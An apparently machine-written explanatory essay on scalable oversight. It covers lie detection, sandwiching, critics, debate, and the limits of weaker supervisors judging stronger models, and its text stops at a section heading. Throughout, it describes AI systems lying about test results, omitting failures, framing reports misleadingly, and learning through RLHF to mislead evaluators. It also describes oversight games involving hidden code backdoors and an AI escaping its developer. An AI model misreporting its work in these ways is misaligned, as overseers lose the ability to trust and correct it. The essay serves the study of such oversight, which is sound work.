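# Judging Whether a Stronger Model Is Lying: Scalable Oversight and Its Limits

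## What counts as lying, and what a weaker supervisor can see

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems when the supervisor could not check their work alone. The supervisor, a person or a weaker model, has to decide whether to accept a more capable model's output. A second model can help by looking for mistakes, or two models can argue against each other. A related line of research builds lie detectors, which score whether a model is stating something it believes to be false, rather than whether its output contains mistakes. Both respond to the worry that a capable model could give a wrong or misleading answer without being caught.

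Take a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on its own. It has changed a program and run 60 tests on the result. 48 passed and 12 failed. It reports to a manager who cannot read the test logs and who must decide from the report whether the change goes ahead. The agent might send any of these:

1. Honest report: "48 of the 60 tests passed and 12 failed."
2. Honest mistake: "All 60 tests passed." The agent misread the log and takes this to be so.
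3. Lie: "All 60 tests passed." The agent read the log correctly.
4. Omission: "48 tests passed."
5. Selective truth: "Every core test passes, and the change is ready for review." The 12 failures all fall outside the group of tests that the project labels core, and a reviewer can indeed now open the change.

The mistake and the lie are the same sentence, word for word. A manager who has only the sentence cannot tell them apart.

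### Falsehood, lie and deception

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, but whether it is a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The agent that misread its log did not believe its statement was false, so it did not lie.

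On this account, a lie can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He is lying, because he believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery and the guards find him there. The coding agent would also be lying if it saw 12 failures in a log and said "all 60 tests passed", not knowing that the log was out of date and that all 60 had passed in a later run.

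Researchers who study language models keep the belief condition but tend to loosen the one about intention. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and does not require deceptive intent. The model must hold the contrary belief in the context where it speaks. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. The training may have changed its belief, or taught it to repeat the claim without believing anything about it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) says a model lies when its statement S differs from its belief B (S ≠ B) and it intends the receiver to believe S. The benchmark does not check intent separately because its scenarios supply it, as with a press statement in which a false figure would mislead readers.

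Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives to neutral questions when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. A model lies when it states something it believes is false, and it makes an honest mistake when it states something false that it believes is true. It is hard to tell which of the two a given statement is.

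Deception is broader than lying. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as producing outputs that "systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in recipients". This definition doesn't mention the model's own beliefs, so an agent that regularly misreads its logs and misinforms its manager as a result would count as deceptive even if it never lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) studies a narrower category, strategic deception, which it defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

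### How a report misleads, and why

The manager can be misled without being told anything false. Shi and colleagues sort misleading outputs by mechanism. Fabrication means producing false content, so a false report that "all 60 tests passed" counts whether or not the agent misread the log. Omission means failing to provide relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion, or more plainly selective truth, means making a technically true statement that misleads through its framing, emphasis or implications.

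Psychologists who study negotiation draw nearly the same lines. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to give a false impression. In its example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate is negotiating with her. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but they lead her to conclude wrongly that others could take the job if she refuses. Neither paltering nor omission is lying on the traditional definition, because the palterer believes what he says and the omitter makes no statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia also records writers who would count any intentional deception as a lie.

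Omission and selective truth overlap, since a report can omit something by making a true statement, as "48 tests passed" does. That report leaves out only one number, though, and a manager who remembers that there were 60 tests can find it by subtraction. The wording of "every core test passes, and the change is ready for review" is more misleading, because "core" suggests that the other tests hardly matter and "ready" suggests that somebody has settled the question. A fact-checker who went claim by claim would pass either report. Most benchmarks would too, since only 18% of the 50 that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for omission.

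Mechanism describes the output, and Shi and colleagues separately place the cause of the output on a scale from behavioural to strategic. They imagine a chatbot telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have filled the gap with a plausible sentence, or it may have access to mixed evidence and agree with the user anyway because human raters rewarded agreement during training. Both would be behavioural deception, a side effect of training. The deception is strategic if the model has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and makes the claim because misleading the user serves that objective. On their account, calling an output strategic requires evidence that the model has the objective, that it represents misleading the user as useful to that objective, and that it chose the output for that reason.

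The output is the same under every explanation, so Shi and colleagues attach the label to the best-supported explanation and look for evidence outside the output, such as how the behaviour shifts when the incentives change, what the model writes in its reasoning, and what its internal activity encodes. Smith and colleagues borrow a comparison from the study of animals. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden is harder to classify, and one test is whether it stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. A similar test for the coding agent would vary what the manager can see. If the agent stops claiming "all 60 tests passed" whenever the manager has the logs open, that is some evidence of strategy, though the agent might instead have learned a simple cue.

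An agent can lie without acting strategically. For example, it may have correctly read the 12 failures but report success only because its training rewarded cheerful summaries. An agent can also act strategically without lying, by working out which true sentences will get the change approved.

### In what sense the supervisor is weaker

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their answers. If the manager approves "all 60 tests passed" and the approval is used in training, the agent learns to report this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Human feedback has to stay accurate even when models outperform human experts, and scalable oversight tries to achieve this by using the models' own growing abilities to help the judge.

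The manager in the example lacks access to evidence. Kenton and colleagues reproduce this situation with reading-comprehension tasks in which the stronger models see an article and the judge does not. The judge sees only the passages that the models choose to quote, and a tool confirms that each quotation is genuine. A manager who saw only a log excerpt chosen by the agent would be in the same position as the judge.

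A supervisor may also lack skill. A manager could have every log open and still not understand what a failure means. Kenton and colleagues objected that studies of debate between language models had relied mainly on hiding an article from the judge, which is an artificial limit, whereas the lasting gap between people and very capable systems is likely to include mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. They therefore added tasks in which judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses only tasks of this kind, and the gap in ability between its models varies considerably. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solves 12.5%. On programming problems, one pair scores 73.7% and 65.2%, so the judge is nearly as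 capable as the stronger model.

Time also limits what a supervisor can see. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists it separately from expertise, noting that an agent may act faster than a person can review its work. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model a human checker who has a fixed amount of effort and whose reliability also depends on expertise, fatigue and how demanding each check is. They propose replacing one large check with several small ones, some chosen at random so that the model cannot steer the checker away from the problem.

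The test example shows what this buys. Suppose the manager can now read test results but has time for only five of the 60, and picks them at random. If the agent has falsely reported that all 60 passed, the chance that all five picks are among the 48 passes is

(48 × 47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.31,

so the manager catches the false report about 69 times in 100. Had only one test failed, five picks would find it about 8 times in 100. More checks help, but Zhang and colleagues point out that they also have a price, because people make mistakes when they check. If the manager misreads a passing result as a failure 2 times in 100, and rejects the report at the first apparent failure, a true report of 60 passes survives five checks only about 90 times in 100. And none of this works for a manager who cannot tell a pass from a fail.

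In many experiments, a weaker language model takes the place of the human supervisor, and Kenton and colleagues give cost and speed as the reasons. Their study tested several protocols and judges on nine tasks of 128 questions each, which took about five million model calls. Experimenters use questions with known answers instead of an expert panel, so they can identify errors that the judge cannot.

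A model standing in for a human supervisor mostly reproduces the gap in skill or access. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a second model as the checker, and they say these do not estimate how reliably a person would carry out the checks. Model judges also have their own biases, such as favouring an answer for its length or its position on the page. A result with a model judge is therefore good evidence about whether a method can work across a gap in ability, but much weaker evidence about how well a tired manager would use it.

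### Whether the answer is right, and whether the model believes it

Elasky and colleagues ask the judge to label an answer correct or incorrect. The model that produced the answer argues for it, so a wrong answer is ordinarily a mistake. In Kenton and colleagues' main consultancy experiments, the single model advising the judge had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which comes closer to lying on instruction. The two studies score the judge differently, but both compare its verdict with the known truth about the answer, and neither measures what the other model believed.

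Overseers check whether an answer is correct, or correct and complete. To call it a lie, they also need to know that the model believed otherwise. Ren and colleagues criticize developers for presenting tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes a model that knows more appear more honest. They measured the two separately, comparing the model's belief with the truth for accuracy and its statement with its belief for honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure to lie (−0.60). These opposite trends show that the two tests measure different things, though the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trends may not hold for current systems.

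The table shows what each kind of method could catch if it worked perfectly.

| | The agent believes its statement | The agent believes the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Honest report. Nothing to catch in the statement itself. Omission and selective truth also belong here, and only a check on what is missing or misleading can reach them. | A lie that happens to be true (the out-of-date log). Only a lie detector can reach it. |
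| The statement is false | Honest mistake. A check for correctness can reach it; a lie detector should stay silent. | Lie. A check for correctness and a lie detector can both reach it. |

The columns hardly matter if the manager only wants to know whether to release this change, because 12 tests fail either way. They matter for deciding what to do about the agent. Cooney and colleagues observe that a single harmful act can be hard to tell from a mistake unlikely to recur, whereas evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a stronger reason to expect more harm. If the agent misread the log, it needs to read logs better, but if it lied, the manager has reason to recheck the reports they have already accepted.

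Some cases fit neither column. An agent that never opened the log and writes "all 60 tests passed" because reports usually end that way may have no belief about the result. Ren and colleagues label a case "no belief" when a model's answers to neutral questions are missing or inconsistent, and they do not count it as a lie. The agent's report is still as bad as a lie for the manager, and only checking whether it is correct would expose it.

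A direct question can move a report from one cell to another. If the agent that mentioned only the 48 is asked "did any tests fail?", it must admit the failures, evade the question, or say something it believes to be false, which a lie detector could then catch. Smith and colleagues suggest building a detector that questions a model after a task and tests whether it believes its own answers. People respond to direct questions in a similar way. Rogers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never revealed the fault to buyers who did not ask about it directly. Direct questions made sellers far more likely to reveal it, though some lied outright when asked.

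## Measuring how often the supervisor is fooled

A manager who approves a false report rarely finds out. Even if the change it describes breaks something months later, people may not connect the fault with the approval. So before giving the manager any help, someone has to test how well the manager judges reports alone, using ones that another person has already checked. An engineer could read the logs for 100 past changes and note which reports were correct. The manager would judge the same reports without the logs, and the engineer would count the errors.

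### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asked how people could get the best possible health advice from GPT-3, then a leading language model. GPT-3 had learned a lot about symptoms and remedies and seemed capable of giving better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it tended to imitate a random internet user. Researchers call this kind of experiment sandwiching because the model's medical knowledge falls between that of most users and that of doctors. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts only grade the result. People supervising a model that outperforms everyone will have no expert to ask, so Cotra agreed with a commenter that training should not involve experts or any data they produce.

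*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts adjust their method until they are convinced that the model performs well, and experts then check whether it does. Researchers repeat the cycle with better methods, hoping to find one that works the first time on a new task without an expert to check it.

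Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. The other answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. On the exam questions, participants alone got 57% right, the model alone got 66% at best, and participants using the model got 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%, compared with 94% for people with no time limit.

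Help from the model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underrating their answers to slightly overrating them. When the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept the model's confident false claims because they knew too little to check them. A manager's own confidence is therefore a poor substitute for the test.

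The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people in each group. The researchers dropped one person from each group who had outperformed the model without its help, which they admit makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which is feedback that a manager approving real changes doesn't get.

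Sandwiching requires someone who knows the answer, so it works for fewer questions as models overtake the experts. Experimenters can partly get around this by weakening the supervisor. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could solve a task and giving them too little time or too few facts, much as the five-minute limit did. But a skilled reader in a hurry may fail differently from someone who would never understand the text, so the supervisor in the experiment should have the same limitations as the real one.

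### Which number to record

Suppose that 80 of the engineer's 100 reports are correct and 20 are wrong, and the manager accepts all of them. The manager's verdicts are 80% accurate, but the wrong acceptance rate is 100%, because the manager accepted all 20 wrong reports. Accuracy also depends on how good the agent is. If the agent got 95 reports right, the same manager could accept every report without checking it and be 95% accurate.

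Macro-F1 is a single score that exposes this manager. It starts from two quantities for each verdict. Precision is the share of the manager's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct reports to which the manager gives that verdict. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "correct", precision is 80/100 and recall is 80/80, which gives an F1 of about 0.89. The manager never gives the verdict "wrong", so recall and F1 for that verdict are both zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.44, so it gives the 20 wrong reports as much weight as the 80 correct ones.

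| Manager's behaviour on the 100 reports | Accuracy | Wrong reports accepted | Correct reports rejected | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Rejects everything | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0.17 |
| Accepts half of each kind, as a coin would | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Accepts 70 correct and 10 wrong | 80% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.69 |

Accepting everything scores about the same as tossing a coin. The manager in the last row has the same accuracy as the one who accepts everything, yet stops half of the wrong reports. Macro-F1 still changes with the mix of correct and wrong reports, so it is only useful for comparing managers who judged the same set. The main number to record is the wrong acceptance rate, along with the share of correct reports rejected, because a manager who approves nothing would have a wrong acceptance rate of zero.

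The set also needs plenty of wrong reports. If the manager accepts 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong reports accepted runs from about 27% to 73%. With 100 out of 200, it narrows to between 43% and 57%.

### What training on approval did

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the wrong acceptance rate before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve, then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The study used two language models of about seven billion parameters each, small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

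For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests. They then recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task and earned more for correct judgements.

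| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. With the first reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, and they spent slightly longer judging the programs the model wrote after training than those it wrote before. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model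 was right more often and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check they ran with GPT-4o. The reward models received no passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could only learn to sound convincing. For the programming tasks, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

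Chandna and colleagues then retrained with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both the language model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had ended near 50% after the original training. When they went back to truncated passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming experiment or the training with the other reward model.

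Wen and colleagues reply in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is debatable.

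The dispute is mostly about the cause. The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, and the critique does not change that count. The result on the question task, however, comes from training that rewarded persuasion when the model could not answer accurately, and ordinary RLHF may not have the same effect. The critique weakens the programming result less, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the cut inputs explained most of it. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. A manager therefore has reason to repeat the test whenever the agent has had further training on the manager's approvals, because the approval rate would rise whether the agent had become better or more persuasive.

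### How the problem grows with the capability gap

A wrong acceptance rate describes one supervisor facing one model, and the next model may be stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the gap widens. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that either one wins. If the overseer has rating G in some game and the model it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

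p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers ran matches between 14 models and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the model under oversight. They plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena and fitted lines. A steep line means that general ability helps a lot in that role. The lines matter because a 400-point gap in general ability can correspond to a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

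There were four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models arguing opposite sides. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program for a deliberately hidden fault, and in Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer. Stronger overseers did better in all four. In Debate and Wargames, the models under oversight barely benefited from being stronger. In Backdoor Code they benefited more than the overseers did, but only because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

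Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 general points above the overseer. They allowed for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and they chose the number of stages that worked best. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages at 70% each would succeed together only 49% of the time. The estimated success rate was 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It was 51.7% in Debate, where a judge choosing at random would get 50%. Success generally became less likely as the gap widened.

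These figures are less certain than their precision suggests. The 14 models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap tested was 274 points, well short of 400. The models also acted against their overseers because they were prompted to. There is better evidence that the effect of a capability gap varies greatly between tasks, so a manager who has tested how well they judge test reports has learned little about how well they would judge security reviews.

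*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can judge whether agents of different sizes are being deceptive. Four sizes of Qwen-2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each judged agents of all four sizes, making 16 pairings. The agents had to read a file and produce something from it, and in some runs the researchers had broken the tools. An agent counted as deceptive if it then presented a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. Model judges that read the record and gave a verdict were right 78–85% of the time about the 7B agents, but only 62–71% about the 72B agents.

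Half of the runs were deceptive and half were not, so a judge who accepted everything would score only 50%, and accuracy isn't inflated as it was in the manager's case. But accuracy still doesn't determine the wrong acceptance rate. With 200 runs of each kind, an accuracy of 62% means 152 errors, and the judge could have accepted anywhere from none to 76% of the deceptive runs.

Sometimes a weak supervisor is warned and accepts anyway. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate over a used car whose seller knew the transmission was failing. Another small model read the seller's private reasoning and alerted the buyer when it detected concealment. With these alerts, a 27-billion-parameter buyer facing a 235-billion-parameter seller walked away 41% of the time, up from about 8%. A two-billion-parameter buyer facing the same seller also walked away less than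 half the time. Accepting a deal isn't always a mistake if the price has dropped enough, and Coffey and colleagues tested only one scenario, without significance tests. These results are still a reason to score the supervisor's final decision as well as whether it was told about the problem.

### Turning requirements into formal checks

Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy that replaces the judge's overall verdict with answers to small questions. A language model breaks the user's requirements into these questions, most of them yes-or-no, and answers each from the record of what the agent did. A logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions holds, then combines the answers.

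In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but the flight lands on March 16 and the hotel booking starts on March 15. The budget condition holds and the date condition fails, so the solver rejects the booking. A judge reading the whole record might easily miss the one-day difference. For the broken tools, one of the rules was

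tool error AND substantive answer AND NOT disclosed → deceptive.

A similar rule would catch the coding agent's claim that "all 60 tests passed" if the checking system could read the log, even if the manager could not.

With these checks, accuracy across the 16 pairings stayed between 91% and 96%, and the smallest judge stayed above 90% on the largest agents. This is a large improvement, but the test suited the method unusually well because the rule above is almost the same as the researchers' definition of a deceptive run. The method did less well on VitaBench, a set of delivery, shopping and travel tasks with many kinds of constraint. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, it scored 64–82% depending on the agent, compared with 59–74% when the same judge gave a plain verdict.

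The solver guarantees only the logic. A language model still has to choose the right questions and answer them correctly, and Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to those two steps. The method suits requirements that somebody can state in advance and check against a record, such as budgets, dates, test results or whether a file opened. It is much less useful for judging whether a design is sound or a legal argument is persuasive, because those judgements are hard to reduce to yes-or-no facts. It also does not test what the agent believes, so an agent that misread the tool's error message would get the same "deceptive" verdict as one that lied about it.

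## Adding a critic that points out flaws

The model answers, a second copy of it writes down what is wrong with the answer, and the supervisor checks the criticism and decides whether to accept the answer. Unlike a formal check, a critic can look for problems that nobody listed in advance.

Suppose the coding agent reports that "all 60 tests passed" and the manager asks a second copy of the agent to criticize the report. The critic reads the log and replies that test 41 failed, citing the line that records the failure. The manager could not have worked through the whole log but may be able to read that one line, which would be enough to confirm the failure. A few random checks would probably have missed it.

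### Why checking a flaw can be easier than finding it

The procedure assumes that confirming a flaw takes less skill or effort than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) started the work on language-model critics from this premise in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One of their tasks, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, shows why the assumption can hold. The model has to set the variables in a long formula so that every clause is true, and each clause has three variables. A critic only has to name one clause that the answer leaves false. The supervisor can then confirm the flaw by checking that clause's three variables, however long the formula is.

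*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) states the requirement formally. A critique is a claim together with a witness w, which is the evidence for it, such as a failing test or a counterexample. For a question q and an answer a, the critique is valid for a verifier V with budget B if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD.

Validity therefore depends on who is checking. The log line is a good witness only for a manager who knows what "FAILED" means. A critic may also claim that nobody could check an answer within the budget because it leaves out steps the verifier would need. This claim gives the manager a reason to send a report back without knowing whether it is wrong.

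The premise fails when no small piece of evidence can settle the question. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) notes that it is much harder for a judge to derive a result independently than to confirm a faulty step. Some questions are also circular. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which raises complex economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

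Even where the premise holds, it helps only with flaws that the critic reports, so an answer that draws no criticism may still be wrong.

### Flaws the critic recognizes but does not report

Saunders and colleagues trained models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. Because the same model learned both tasks, any information it had about mistakes in its summaries should also have been available when it criticized them. The researchers then asked people hired to assess the summaries to write as many criticisms of each one as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from the model, with duplicates removed and those it rated most helpful listed first. They could use each criticism as written, edit it or ignore it.

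With the critic's help, labellers found about 50% more criticisms in roughly the same time per criticism. On summaries written by the model, the share in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, though labellers also found more serious ones. The task was not hard for people. It also had no answer key, so labellers may have accepted some bad criticisms. The researchers partly addressed this by including summaries with known flaws that people had written to mislead.

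The researchers also tested whether a model could explain every flaw it could detect. For each question, they took two of the model's answers and tried to pick the better one in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticized each answer and a person judged how serious each criticism was. If using the scores leads to better picks than using the criticisms, the model can tell that some answers are flawed without being able or inclined to explain why.

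The scores did better on summaries and 3-SAT, while the criticisms did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test. On summaries, the gap was about the same size for small and large models, so nothing suggested that it would close as models improved. Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge, since a model might give a summary a bad score because the style resembles that of a careless writer, without having found a particular flaw.

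The manager sees the same clean review whether the critic found no flaws or found some and withheld them. If the critic knows that test 41 failed, mentioning only a spelling mistake is an omission, while writing "I found no problems" is a lie. A manager who asks a copy of the agent for a second opinion therefore still needs to know whether the model is honest.

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which exposes some of the flaws they leave out of the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, gave models 3,146 defective questions, such as ones with an image that contradicted the text. Across the five models whose reasoning they compared with the final response, the reasoning identified the defect 47% of the time on average, and the response mentioned it 28% of the time. The response left out 46% of the defects that the reasoning had identified, and this share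 ranged from 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 68% for Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. *RPCBench* (2026) found a lower share, about 27%, for seven models answering requests for recommendations that rested on faulty premises.

Neither benchmark measures lying. The models were answering users, and nobody had asked them to report defects. Li and colleagues also counted silent corrections as failures, though these may be harmless. A model told to criticize may report more of what it notices, but a supervisor can't assume that its final answer includes everything it noticed while reasoning.

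### Critics for code and the problem of invented flaws

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. To get difficult cases with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and record each one. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

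CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer lists of criticisms included more real bugs but also more nonexistent ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's review and removed or edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread over many lines, which are harder for a critic to point to.

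OpenAI later built a reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs, and now applies it to every proposed code change inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

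Suppose catching a real bug saves four hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves an average of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 hour. At 20%, the average is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.5 hours, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. A manager worried about lies would consider a missed problem much more serious, and should want to hear about less certain problems too.

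The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it has learned to avoid its own checks. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by the model and 53% of its comments on human code. The researchers take these rates as a sign that the reviewer is still about as effective on the model's own code, but they acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways.

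### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The contractors in the CriticGPT study were skilled programmers. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic also helps a judge that is weaker than the model it oversees. In each of their five pairings, the stronger model answered a question, and a copy of it said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. Three pairings worked on 976 programming problems and two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The researchers call this a debate, but the critic was free to agree, so it acted more like a reviewer than an opponent who has to argue the other side.

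The judge saw the answer alone, the answer with its author's defence (consultancy), the answer with one critique, or the answer with a critique and further argument from both sides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post on the same experiments, give the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Answer alone | With author's defence | With one critique | With critique and rebuttals |
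|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Compared with consultancy, the full exchange raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 in the top three rows. A simpler prompt for the judge in the larger Qwen pairing reduced that gain to 0.07, mostly because the judge did better under consultancy. The researchers consider 0.07 the more reliable figure. The other two pairings showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could easily have missed a gain smaller than about 0.03 to 0.05.

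The gains over consultancy came mainly from rejecting wrong answers. As a share of all verdicts, wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 9.2 for Opus and 10.0 for Gemini. Most of the answers were right, so the falls are larger when measured against wrong answers only. Calculated from the same counts, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for Qwen, 70% to 47% for Opus and 49% to 22% for Gemini. The judges rejected no more right answers than under consultancy.

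Comparing the critic with consultancy makes the critic look better, because a one-sided defence makes judges more willing to accept wrong answers. The answer alone is a more realistic baseline, since a manager without a critic would see only the report. Against that baseline, one critique still reduced wrong acceptances for the Qwen and Gemini judges, but it raised them for the Opus judge, from about 40% of wrong answers to 49%. The Opus judge's macro-F1 still improved, because it had been rejecting many right answers and the critique led it to accept them.

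Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94–99% of questions, and leaving them out cut the cost per question by at least half. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study did not test.

A commenter on the forum post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, so a critic could raise the score just by making the judge accept less often. Elasky and colleagues replied that random judges with the same acceptance rates as the larger Qwen pairing's would differ by only about one point, while that pairing's scores differed by 14. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three pairings that gained.

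### Two conditions for a gain

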